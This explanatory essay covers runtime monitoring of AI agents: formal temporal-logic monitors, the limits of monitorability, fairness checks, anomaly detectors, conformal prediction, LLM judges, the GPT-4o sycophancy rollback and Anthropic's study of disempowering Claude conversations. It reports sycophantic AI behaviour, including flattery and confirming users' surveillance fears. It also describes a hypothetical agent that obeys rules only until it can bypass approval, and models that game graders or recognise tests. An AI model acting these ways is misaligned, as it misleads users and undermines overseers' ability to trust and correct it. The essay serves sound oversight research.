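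Approvals are not inherently hard to record. Kekatos and colleagues also examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a benchmark with airline and retail tasks. Its policy requires the agent to ask users before changing anything, and in 52.5% of the runs the user explicitly gave permission before the agent made a change. A shop that already routes large refunds through an approval system is probably better able to record approvals than the AgentDojo results suggest.

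### Why one formalism does not suit every rule

LTL can express the order of approval and payment. To link each approval to its own refund, the shop needs a first-order logic, which can refer to individual items:

for every refund r, large(r) → approve(r) at some earlier time

This closes the gap that let the $2,000 payment through. If approvals also expire after a day, the monitor needs a logic with time limits. Kekatos and colleagues used metric first-order temporal logic, which has both features. In logs they wrote to test time limits, their monitor accepted a data export 12 hours after consent but flagged the same export after 48 hours.

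Spending limits require arithmetic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that a basic temporal logic with only true and false values cannot compute a rate over a moving period. A rule against sending customers' card numbers in messages requires checking the text itself. Some systems combine several methods. *MENTOR* (2026) describes one that uses LTL for the order of tool calls, a separate formalism for the values passed to each tool, and a language model to label ordinary-language text. If the language model supplies a wrong label, the formal part can give a wrong verdict even when its logic is correct.

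Ferrando built AgenticRV, a software layer that lets different monitors watch the same agent. Its adapters take events from three common systems for running and connecting agents and convert them to a shared format. The layer sends each monitor only the fields it needs and translates the monitor's verdict into a common vocabulary. A separate policy then combines the verdicts and determines, for example, whether to block a tool call.

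Permanent verdicts cause a problem when a monitor can block actions. Suppose the refund agent tries to make an unapproved payment and the monitor blocks it. The attempt still happened, so a monitor that forbids such attempts stays in its violated state and would then block even properly approved refunds. Ferrando suggests a check that tests only whether the current request is allowed, given what has actually happened. A separate monitor can keep the permanent record for auditors.

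The main experiment used an agent workflow for responding to computer incidents. The first monitor, which used temporal logic, required recent approval and a recent backup point before the agent attempted a repair, and rejected reports that the application had labelled as containing secrets. The second was an ordinary program that checked each report's destination and searched its text for a particular string that marked a secret key. Ferrando ran seven scripted sequences containing 28 safe requests and 6 unsafe ones.

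| Active monitors | Unsafe requests carried out (of 6) | Safe requests blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Temporal logic only | 2 | 0 |
| Report checker only | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The temporal monitor missed a report to an unapproved destination and a secret report that the application had wrongly labelled as clean. The report checker missed a repair without approval and another whose approval had expired. In a second experiment, removing the incident numbers allowed the agent to use an approval for one incident to send a report about another.

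In these experiments, the two monitors complemented each other on cases built to need both. Because a script chose the actions, the results don't measure how often the monitors would catch a real agent's mistakes. Ferrando also ran four examples with a small language model, but describes them only as illustrations. The shared layer still left much to do by hand. Even for this small application, someone had to decide what counted as an approval and write 57 lines of code to turn events into propositions for the temporal monitor.

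### Translating rules with language models

Few shop managers can write temporal logic, but a language model could translate their rules into it. In *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025), an earlier paper on combining language models with runtime verification, Ferrando sees this as a way to make formal monitoring accessible, since manual translation is slow and error-prone. But he cautions that language models invent things, misread context and give no formal guarantees. A subtle flaw in a translated rule could undermine the safety the monitor is supposed to provide. He therefore wants people to review the translations, and he wants the monitors to be built from them using formal methods.

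In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested how common such flaws are. They gave six language models 15 requirements from real software documents, asked each model for five translations of each, and checked all 450 formulas by hand. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2, though newer models may well do better. The most common error was leaving out part of the requirement, which happened 32 times. In 23 cases, the formula could be true even though the system had violated the requirement.

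Most models failed on a requirement that allowed an operator to override a system manually except under two conditions. A typical translation permitted the override if neither condition held, but did not forbid it when either did. The same mistake with the refund rule would produce "if a person has approved a large refund, the agent may pay it". A monitor checking that formula would never raise an alarm, however many unapproved refunds the agent paid.

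A formula can also have the right logic but refer to the wrong events. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) points out that existing systems achieve near-perfect scores on older benchmarks, but that these scores don't measure whether a system can connect the propositions to a new setting. For the refund agent, a translator might produce ¬large U approve but define "approve" as any message containing the word "approved", which a customer could satisfy by typing that word.

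Newcomb and Ochoa recommend checking translations with the model's own explanation and with a tool that draws a formula as a timeline. Example traces are another check that requires no knowledge of logic. A manager can say that a $620 payment before approval should count as a violation, and running the translated monitor on that trace would expose the faulty version of the refund rule.

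## Which properties can never be settled by observation?

A manager can translate a rule into logic correctly and still get a monitor that never reaches a verdict, because for some requirements no finite record is enough to decide whether the system meets them. Two of the refund agent's four requirements raise this problem: the agent should eventually answer every request, and customers with the same case should get the same decision.

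### Good and bad prefixes

A monitor has only the beginning of a trace, called a prefix. Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, calls a prefix good if every infinite continuation satisfies the property and bad if none does. The monitor reports "satisfied" for a good prefix and "violated" for a bad one. A prefix is ugly if no further events can turn it into a good or bad one, so the monitor will report "undecided" forever.

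These terms give exact definitions of three classes of property:

- In a safety property, every trace that violates the property has a bad prefix.
- In a co-safety property, every trace that satisfies the property has a good prefix.
- In a liveness property, no finite trace is a bad prefix.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the formal definition of liveness. In that paper, a safety property forbids some "bad thing" that, if it happens, happens at an identifiable point and cannot be remedied. A liveness property requires some "good thing" that could still happen in any unfinished run, whatever has happened so far.

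The version of the $500 rule that covers every refund is a safety property. An unapproved payment of $620 is a bad prefix, because no later event can repair it. But the rule has no good prefixes, because the agent's next payment may always be the first unapproved one. The monitor can therefore report a violation, but never that the agent has permanently satisfied the rule. Some other safety properties can be settled either way. For example, the monitor can give a final verdict on "The agent's first action is an order lookup" after one action.

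Co-safety properties are the reverse of safety properties. The first review permanently satisfies "a manager eventually reviews the agent", but observation can't show that a review will never happen, however long it continues. The negation of a safety property is always a co-safety property, so one unapproved refund both violates the $500 rule and satisfies "the agent eventually pays an unapproved refund".

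*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) shows that if runs can stop at any moment, no monitor can both catch every violation of a property and confirm every success, unless all runs satisfy the property or none do. A run that stops before its first event either satisfies or violates the property, so the monitor must give a verdict before it has seen anything. Verdicts are permanent, so that verdict must be correct for every possible run.

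Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For any property P, let P̄ be the set of traces with no bad prefix for P. P̄ is a safety property that contains P. Let Q be the set of traces that are in P or outside P̄. The intersection of P̄ and Q is exactly P. Q is a liveness property because every finite trace can be continued into Q. If the trace can be continued into P, that continuation is also in Q. If it cannot, the trace is a bad prefix, so all its continuations are outside P̄ and therefore in Q.

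P and P̄ have the same bad prefixes, so a monitor that looks for violations of P checks only P̄, the safety part. If the shop requires the agent to pay no unapproved refunds and to eventually answer the customer, the monitor can catch an unapproved refund but not a failure to answer.

### When a verdict stays within reach

A property is monitorable if a final verdict is still possible after every finite trace. That is, every finite trace u has a finite continuation v such that uv is a good or a bad prefix. Equivalently, the property has no ugly prefixes.

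All safety properties are monitorable, and Bollig gives a short proof. If all continuations of a finite trace u satisfy the property, u is already a good prefix. Otherwise some continuation violates it, and by the definition of safety, that violation shows after finitely many events. Following the continuation that far gives a bad prefix. The proof for co-safety properties swaps good and bad.

Some monitorable properties belong to neither class, and some LTL formulas are not monitorable at all:

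safety ∪ co-safety ⊊ monitorable ⊊ LTL

The symbol ⊊ means that the left-hand class lies inside the right-hand one and is smaller. The formulas in this table are among Bollig's examples. In them, G means "always", F means "eventually" and ∨ means "or".

| Formula | Example | Safety | Co-safety | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G p | Every payment has approval | Yes | No | Yes |
| F p | A manager eventually reviews the agent | No | Yes | Yes |
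| F p ∨ G r | A manager eventually reviews the agent, or its payments stay off forever | No | No | Yes |
| G F p | Managers review the agent again and again, without end | No | No | No |

The third property is monitorable because a review at any point would settle it. It is not a safety property, because switching payments on without a review does not violate it as long as a review may still come. It is also not a co-safety property, because payments may stay off forever, and no finite record can prove that they will. In the last row, neither a thousand past reviews nor a year without one shows whether there will be another.

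In *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) point out that a property can be monitorable even if only one of the two final verdicts is reachable. For example, an alarm for the violation of "a manager eventually reviews the agent" will never run. Chen and colleagues built a tool that reports which verdicts a formula allows. The tool can also reveal mistakes, because if a developer expects both verdicts and it finds only one, the formula probably doesn't mean what the developer intended.

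Researchers define monitorability differently. Some require a monitor to catch every violation or confirm every success. The combined rule about refunds and answers does not meet that requirement, but it is monitorable under the definition above because an unapproved refund could still violate it after any trace. Aceto and colleagues therefore treat monitorability as a spectrum, in which more properties qualify as the guarantees required of a monitor become weaker.

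### The promise of an eventual answer

Whether a monitor can check the promise of an eventual answer depends on what counts as a run. If each run is the handling of one request, the promise is simply "the agent eventually answers". That is a co-safety property, so the monitor can confirm an answer but can never report that none will come. The shop, however, probably cares about the agent's whole period of service, with request after request. Over such a trace the requirement is:

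G (request → F answer)

This property is not monitorable. To prove it, take any finite trace u.

1. u is not a bad prefix. The agent could answer every open request, and no further requests might arrive. That continuation satisfies the property.
2. u is not a good prefix. A new request could arrive that the agent never answers. That continuation violates the property.

Since u was arbitrary, no finite trace is good or bad. Every prefix is therefore ugly, meaning that no continuation of it can produce a final verdict.

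Ferrando and Cardoso (2021) argue in *Towards Partial Monitoring* that engineers need not discard every non-monitorable property. Some of these properties still allow a verdict on certain traces. A monitor can check them until it reaches a state from which no verdict is possible, then switch off to save computing power. This doesn't help with the property that every request is eventually answered, because the monitor would switch off before the first request.

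A deadline lets a monitor detect a missing response. Suppose the agent must answer every request within 24 hours. A trace in which a request is still open after 24 hours is a bad prefix, because a later answer cannot undo the delay. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, explains that a response within a time limit has many characteristics of safety, assuming that time keeps moving. The monitor needs its own clock, because if the agent crashes and stops producing events, a monitor that wakes only when a new event arrives won't notice that the deadline has passed.

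The deadline makes the requirement stricter, so an answer after 25 hours now counts as a violation even though the agent kept its promise to answer eventually. Someone also has to choose the deadline. If it is too short, the agent may rush a case that needs a call to the supplier, or send an empty reply just to meet it. If it is too long, the alarm comes after the customer has given up. The monitor can also no longer confirm success, as it could for a single open-ended promise, because a rule about all future requests can always be broken later.

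These drawbacks seem acceptable for most teams. *From Liveness to Promptness* notes that designers who write "eventually" tend to mean a limited wait whose length they don't know. But a monitor needs a specific limit. If the rule requires only that some fixed limit exist, any finite record is compatible with it, because the limit may be longer than every delay so far.

### Equal treatment

Equal treatment is a hyperproperty, a condition on the whole set of traces that a system can produce:

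for all runs π and π′: same case (π, π′) → same decision (π, π′)

*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) gives a security requirement of the same form, in which two runs with the same public input must look the same to an outside observer.

Two logs can show that an agent has broken a rule to treat identical cases alike. If the agent refunds one customer for a kettle that arrived broken and refuses another whose case matches in every respect, no later decision can undo the violation. But no collection of logs can prove that the agent complies. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) explains that a monitor cannot determine whether it has seen every run the system could produce.

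Real cases rarely match exactly, so Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, work with similarity instead. Let D(x) be the system's decision on case x, let d_X measure the distance between cases, and let d_Z measure the distance between decisions. The rule is:

d_X(x, x′) ≤ ε → d_Z(D(x), D(x′)) ≤ δ

The tool Clemont compares each new decision with past ones and shows a human reviewer every earlier case that was similar but had a different outcome. It takes between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision, even for a model with more than 350 million parameters. It still depends on advance specification, because someone has to choose the two distance measures and the thresholds ε and δ. For refunds, that person has to decide whether a broken kettle and a broken toaster are similar cases.

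Gupta and colleagues prove that if the log contains a violation, the model itself breaks the rule. They also prove that if the set of possible inputs is infinite, a log without violations does not establish that the model follows the rule, because a pair of cases that it treats unfairly may not have come up yet. They regard monitoring as a complement to robustness training. In their experiments, such training reduced violations significantly, but the monitors still found a considerable number.

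For other hyperproperties, a monitor cannot even report a violation. Suppose the shop secretly flags some customers as likely fraudsters and doesn't want the agent's messages to reveal the flag. It could require that for every run with a flagged customer, there is a possible run with an unflagged customer in which the agent sends the same messages. If a flagged customer's run has no match in the log, one may still appear later, so the monitor cannot report a violation. It cannot report success either, because a later flagged customer may receive messages that have no match. Stucki and colleagues prove that a large class of requirements of the form "for every run there is another" has this problem.

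### The same decision under another name

A customer called Aisha, whose refund the agent refused, might ask whether it would have paid her if her name were Emily. This question is counterfactual because it concerns a run that did not happen, so the log has no record of that run. Comparing her case with a similar one from a real Emily would give useful evidence, but the cases may differ in other ways, such as the customer's history or the tone of the message.

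To answer the question, the shop has to run the agent again on Aisha's case and change only the name. The model version, the policy and all lookup results must stay the same, and the payment tool must be a dummy so that the test doesn't send real money. One re-run is rarely enough, because a language model can give different answers to identical input. If the agent would approve this case 50% of the time under one name and 70% under the other, one run under each name would produce different decisions 50% of the time. But that would happen 42% of the time even if the approval rate were 70% under both names. With 100 re-runs per name, a gap of 20 percentage points would be fairly hard to explain by chance.

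In related work on formal methods, Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, note that some requirements refer to runs that the system will never produce. They give the monitor generators, functions that construct the missing traces while it works. One example is a rule that simultaneous operations on shared data must have the same result as performing them one at a time in some order. The monitor constructs the possible orders and checks whether any of them gives the observed result. In Aisha's case, a generator can easily change the name in the request, but it cannot supply the agent's decision without predicting it. In practice, that means running the agent, so the check is an experiment rather than an observation.

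### Histories that look the same from outside

The discussion so far has assumed that the monitor observes every relevant event. Often it observes only some of them, so two different histories can produce the same log. If those histories require different verdicts, no monitor that reads only this log can be right about both, even with more computing power or a better logic, because its input is identical in the two cases.

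Suppose the refund agent can send a customer's card number to an outsider through a channel that the shop does not log. Bollig's examples of hidden faults show that the chance of discovering this depends on what happens next:

- If the log looks the same whether or not the agent leaked the number, no monitor that reads only this log can detect the leak.
- If every leak produces a visible charge two steps later, the monitor detects it then.
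- If every leak eventually produces a charge but the delay has no limit, the monitor will eventually detect every leak. But the absence of a charge never proves that there was no leak.
- If the leak takes up a moment at which an honest agent would have logged something, the gap itself reveals it.

The last case shows that timing can be evidence even when the log doesn't show the content of an event. To detect a leak in the first case, the shop has to change what it records, for example by logging all outgoing network traffic.

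### What a model of the system adds

The negative results above mostly assume a black box, a system that might do anything next. If engineers have reliable knowledge of the system, they can rule out some continuations, and more prefixes become good or bad. Stucki and colleagues call this gray-box monitoring. Let S be the set of behaviours that the system can produce. An observation is then a permanent violation if every behaviour in S that extends it violates the property, even if some extensions outside S would satisfy it.

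An assumption about the system can make even the promise of an eventual answer monitorable. Suppose the shop's ticket software prevents anyone from answering a case after it closes. A case that closes unanswered is then a bad prefix, because no possible continuation contains an answer. As long as a case might still close unanswered, the monitor can still reach a verdict. In *Monitorability Under Assumptions*, Henzinger and Saraç study this effect in general and give several examples where an assumption makes a non-monitorable property monitorable.

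A model can also let a monitor confirm a safety property. Bollig describes a system that eventually produces either an error or a harmless signal, after which neither can occur. Once the signal appears, the monitor can report that no error will ever happen. Similarly, if the payment software permanently blocks refunds on closed cases, the monitor can confirm when a case closes that the agent kept the $500 rule in that case.

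The rule about secret fraud flags can also be checked with the generators of Chalupa and colleagues. Engineers would supply a set containing every sequence of messages that the agent could send to an unflagged customer. If a flagged customer receives a sequence outside that set, no unflagged customer could have received the same messages, and the monitor can report a violation immediately. If the set also includes sequences that the agent could never send to an unflagged customer, the monitor will miss some violations but raise no false alarms. This would work for an agent that picks its replies from 40 templates, but it would be nearly useless for one that writes freely, since the set would have to contain almost any text.

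These verdicts are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. If an administrator can reopen closed tickets, the monitor may report a permanent violation that a later answer disproves. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2021) describes monitors that also check whether the trace follows the assumptions. Such a monitor would detect a reopened ticket, but only after the ticket had been reopened. The useful assumptions about an AI agent will probably concern the software around it, because nobody has a comparably reliable model of the language model itself.

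### Dispositions, intentions and situations that have not arisen

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in a given situation. For example, it may be true that an agent would pay an unapproved refund if a customer posed as the shop's owner, even if no customer has ever tried. A log without such an attempt contains no direct evidence either way. One successful attempt would prove that the agent can be fooled, but a failed attempt would show only that it resisted that message on that occasion.

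The shop can stage the situation, just as it can re-run a case under another name. This adds evidence about situations that someone has thought of and can imitate convincingly. Staging works less well when the situation is hard to fake, such as an agent having real control over the company's bank account, or when the model recognises the test.

Agents with different intentions can have identical histories. One agent may follow the $500 rule because it is built to respect the shop's wishes, while another follows it only until it finds a way around the approval system. Until then, both may produce the same log, and no monitor that reads only the log can tell them apart. The shop can forbid the later theft with a safety property and detect it when it happens, but that is too late to warn the shop about the agent's intention.

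A long record can still justify confidence without providing the final verdict that the formal results concern. If the agent has treated 100,000 customers fairly and next month's customers resemble them, it will probably treat most of them fairly too. This inference is weakest for the second agent, whose behaviour changes when circumstances stop resembling the past. To tell the two agents apart earlier, an observer would need evidence from outside the log of actions, such as the model's chain of thought or internal activity, and that evidence would have to differ between them.

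## Can a monitor work without a written specification?

Some automatic monitors work without any rule about what the system should do, just as a manager seems able to recognise a bad refund on sight without a written requirement. Each of these monitors still compares behaviour with some reference, which somebody has to choose before the monitor can run.

| Monitor | Compares behaviour with | What people choose beforehand |
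|---|---|---|
| Formal monitor | A rule in logic | The rule and the events to log |
| Anomaly or out-of-distribution detector | Reference data | The data, a measure of distance and a threshold |
| Conformal prediction | Past cases with known answers | The cases, a score and an error rate |
| Language model acting as judge | A policy in plain language | The policy and the model that interprets it |
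| Human reviewer | The reviewer's own judgment | The reviewer and the material to review |

### Detecting unusual inputs

Suppose the shop adds a neural network that looks at customers' photos and labels each product "broken" or "intact". Nobody can define "broken" in terms of pixels, so engineers trained the network on examples. An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that differ from that training data. One common kind relies on the network's features, which are the numbers it computes from a photo on the way to its answer. It works as follows:

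1. The engineers run the training photos through the network and store the features of each one.
2. They choose a measure of distance, such as the straight-line distance to the nearest stored photo.
3. They measure this distance for ordinary photos that were not in the training set, and set a threshold that 95% of them fall below.
4. When a customer sends a new photo, the detector flags it if its distance is above the threshold.

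This example uses two features, though real networks have hundreds. Suppose the stored photos have features (1, 2), (2, 2) and (6, 5), and the threshold is 3. A new photo at (2, 3) is 1 unit from its nearest neighbour, so it passes. A photo at (10, 8) is √(4² + 3²) = 5 units from its nearest neighbour, so the detector flags it.

The engineers' choices amount to an unwritten rule that a photo is acceptable if it lies within 3 units of a training photo. The threshold limits false alarms to about 5% of ordinary photos, but it does not guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of the network's mistakes.

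### Unusual and wrong are different things

The shop doesn't mind strange photos. It minds paying for a kettle that isn't broken. For this reason, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that engineers should judge monitors by their ability to discard wrong predictions, whether or not the inputs are unusual. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) states this aim exactly. If f(x) is the network's label for photo x and Ω(x) is the correct label, the ideal monitor m gives:

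m(x) = 0 if f(x) = Ω(x), and m(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ Ω(x)

An out-of-distribution detector can fall short of this ideal by raising false alarms or by missing errors. A smashed kettle on a purple carpet may look unlike anything in the training set and trigger an alarm, even though the network may label it correctly. A kettle with a hairline crack may look so much like the intact kettles in hundreds of training photos that the network labels it "intact" and the detector raises no alarm. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies such monitors to camera-guided aircraft landing, calls out-of-distribution detection at best a rough proxy for a model's errors. The network often gets even some of its training examples wrong.

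A further problem, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out, is that a feature-based detector measures whether a photo's features are unusual, not whether the photo itself is. The shop's network learned only to separate broken products from intact ones. If it trained on kettles and a customer sends a photo of a toaster, the toaster's features may match those of an intact kettle, because nothing in training required the network to tell the two apart. The best measure of distance also depends on which unusual inputs will arrive, which engineers rarely know in advance. *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (2021) cites earlier findings that some detectors perform poorly when the unusual inputs differ from the kind their designers assumed.

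These distinctions affect which monitor a team would choose. In experiments on popular image datasets, Guérin and colleagues found that comparing monitors by how well they detect unusual inputs does not identify the best one for detecting errors. Comparing them by how well they detect errors requires someone to supply the correct labels Ω(x), which brings back a specification in the form of examples.

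Some monitors need no labels because they check whether the outputs make sense. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes one that checks an object detector's output for labels of abnormal size or position, labels that flip and objects that suddenly disappear. During a landing, for example, a runway that vanishes for a single video frame would be suspicious even if nobody had labelled that frame. But this works only because engineers already know that runways don't vanish and build that knowledge into the monitor.

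*Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) proposes a five-step process for building monitors. The first step is to define what the system must achieve. The engineers then find the inputs and outputs where it could fail, build a monitor for each, test the monitors, and keep logs after release to find failures the monitors missed. Monitors generally cannot observe directly whether a network is correct or fair, so they measure a surrogate, such as how far the data have shifted.

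Such monitors are needed. In one study that Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues cite, networks found significantly fewer polyps in medical images when the hospital or the lighting changed. To test a monitor of correctness, they propose that engineers artificially alter some data and check that the monitor flags it as unusual. This is much easier than checking the network on all plausible data, but it is less convincing than their case for monitors, because a monitor could pass the test perfectly and still miss every hairline crack.

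### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that starts from an acceptable error rate. Instead of a single label, it gives a set of possible labels, which contains the correct one with a probability that the shop chooses. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a calibration set of n photos with known correct labels. The network must not have trained on them.
2. Give each photo a score s, equal to 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. A high score means a bad prediction.
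3. Choose an error rate α. Calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and let q be the k-th smallest score.
4. For a new photo, calculate the score that each label would have if it were correct. Include every label whose score is at most q.

Suppose the shop has nine calibration photos and accepts an error rate of 20%. The scores, in order, are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.80. Then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.55. A label therefore enters the set if the network gives it a probability of at least 45%. If the network gives "broken" a probability of 90% for a kettle, the set contains only "broken", and the agent can continue. If it gives "broken" 52% and "intact" 48%, the set contains both, and the agent can pass the case to staff.

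The method comes with a coverage guarantee:

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

This guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration photos and the new photo are equally likely to arrive in any order. If that holds and there are no ties, the new photo's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The set contains the correct label whenever the score takes one of the lowest eight places, which has probability 8/10. The guarantee holds regardless of the network's quality, but a network that guessed would usually produce sets containing both labels, which wouldn't help the shop choose between them.

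The guarantee is also an average. If two thirds of the photos show kettles and the rest show toasters, the sets could contain the correct label for 95% of kettles but only 50% of toasters, and overall coverage would still be 80%. A shop that wants equal coverage for both products would need a stronger guarantee than the standard one.

A shift in the data can break the coverage guarantee. Suppose the shop starts selling glass ornaments in December, and the network is bad at spotting cracks in glass. For ten ornament photos, the scores of the correct labels are 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. Only three are at or below 0.55, so coverage falls from 80% to 30%. The other seven sets each contain only the wrong label, and they look as certain to the agent as any correct set. The mathematics is still valid, but it requires exchangeable data, and photos of ornaments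 and kettles are not exchangeable. The shop could recalibrate with labelled ornament photos, but someone would first have to notice the change.

Such shifts are normal in practice. In its report on GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimates how often the model will break policy in real use, but describes the estimates as imperfect, partly because traffic drifts over time. In earlier research, OpenAI could still predict whether a new model would cause very large increases in violations, so an estimate can remain useful after a strict guarantee has failed.

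Conformal prediction doesn't need a definition of "broken", but it does need people who can label photos correctly and a written limit on errors. That limit is a specification of how reliable the system must be.

### Language models as judges

Considerate treatment is harder to label than a broken kettle. The shop could instead write a one-page policy and have a second language model grade each chat against it. The policy is still a written specification, but the second model can apply it to cases that the policy doesn't mention, using what it learned in training about how people use words such as "rude".

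A judge's accuracy is hard to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes using a language model with web access to find factual errors in answers to realistic ChatGPT requests. When people assessed the same claims independently, they agreed with the model 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the model tended to identify errors that the people had missed, so the 25% disagreement rate should not be read as the model's error rate. Human ratings are therefore an imperfect standard even for facts, and they are probably less reliable for manners.

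Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models as judges on a much larger scale. Working mostly at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, they studied whether conversations with Claude might undermine people's beliefs, values or control over their own actions. They wrote a rating scale for each kind of harm, with the levels none, mild, moderate and severe. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, first filtered out irrelevant conversations such as routine coding, and Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest.

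On an evaluation set, more than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human rating. This is a loose standard, because a judge that answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The filter removed roughly one in ten of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of a problem before they reached the main judge.

The judge also misapplied its instructions. One scale was meant to cover people who treat the AI as an authority, for example by calling it "Master", but the judge also flagged some people who demanded that the AI call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues conclude that their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

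### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best argument for monitoring is that it can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. One of the changes was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

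The update had passed OpenAI's checks before release. It generally scored well on prepared test questions, and people seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they described the problem as one of tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy by name. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update.

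OpenAI then monitored early use and feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as the company wanted. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Monitoring the model in real use had revealed within days a fault that the tests before release had missed.

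However, monitoring also contributed to the mistake. The A/B test monitored real users too, but it measured the model's behaviour by their immediate approval, which sycophancy tends to win. OpenAI admits in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Monitoring more users with the same measure might only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the company's release process had no test for it. The testers who sensed a problem were experienced model designers who, in OpenAI's words, had "internalized the Model Spec". Their judgment is some of the best evidence that people can notice a fault before they can describe it, but a written specification had helped to form that judgment.

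The fault soon became a formal test. By August 2025, OpenAI was grading answers to a fixed set of realistic messages for sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* reports these scores, where lower is better:

| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 |

OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the models may partly have learned to satisfy the grader. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% lower in gpt-5-main than in GPT-4o among free users and 75% lower among paying users, which is reassuring given that concern.

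The episode also drew attention to people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had not focused on. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on a model update that October, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists emotional reliance among its new sets of test cases. In May, emotional reliance had still been a research topic outside the release process.

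### The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

GPT-4o's flattery was common enough to show up within days. Finding rarer faults may require deliberately searching a very large number of conversations. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They define people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts seldom reveal someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms.

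According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, compared with about 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments and about 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. A test set of mostly coding tasks would probably have missed the problem.

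The researchers also had a language model describe each relevant conversation, grouped similar descriptions, and summarised the groups without quoting anyone at length. In some groups, people believed they were under surveillance and received replies such as "CONFIRMED". In others, Claude wrote romantic messages in full and advised how many hours to wait before sending them. Some people later regretted sending its drafts and said things like "it wasn't me".

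This was only partly a search without a specification. The percentages measure harms the researchers had defined beforehand, but those definitions drew partly on observation. The researchers chose some of the warning signs they measured, such as emotional attachment to the AI, because these had stood out in their first look at real conversations. The grouping then added details that the definitions didn't contain.

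User ratings would again have been a poor guide. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Approval was lower than average when people appeared to have acted against their own values, but people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave favourable ratings. A monitor that relied on user dissatisfaction would therefore miss people who had not noticed that anything was wrong.

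The study analysed each conversation separately, and someone who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude, so Sharma and colleagues regard their figures for actual harm as likely lower bounds. They found that disempowerment potential rose in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but could not tell whether the cause was the models, the users or the choice of which conversations to rate.

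The researchers used their definitions to build a test of 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. For each prompt, they generated 32 answers and chose among them with a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer. Selecting more strongly for preferred answers did not much change how often the chosen answers were disempowering. Training against this preference model alone would therefore be unlikely to remove the fault, although the grader was noisy and sometimes rated apparently equivalent answers differently. The researchers also published their scales and prompts for other developers to use.

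Anthropic again moved from observation to testing in a later study of personal advice, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The study covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic judge found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when people pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they didn't.

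Anthropic used these patterns to invent training scenarios and to build a stress test. The test gives a new model part of a real conversation in which an older model was sycophantic, and presents the older model's replies as the new model's own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. Anthropic cautions that it can't attribute the improvement to the new scenarios because many things changed between the models. It has also begun to track, in the reports it publishes with new models, whether they respect users' autonomy, though it doesn't say that the disempowerment study prompted this.

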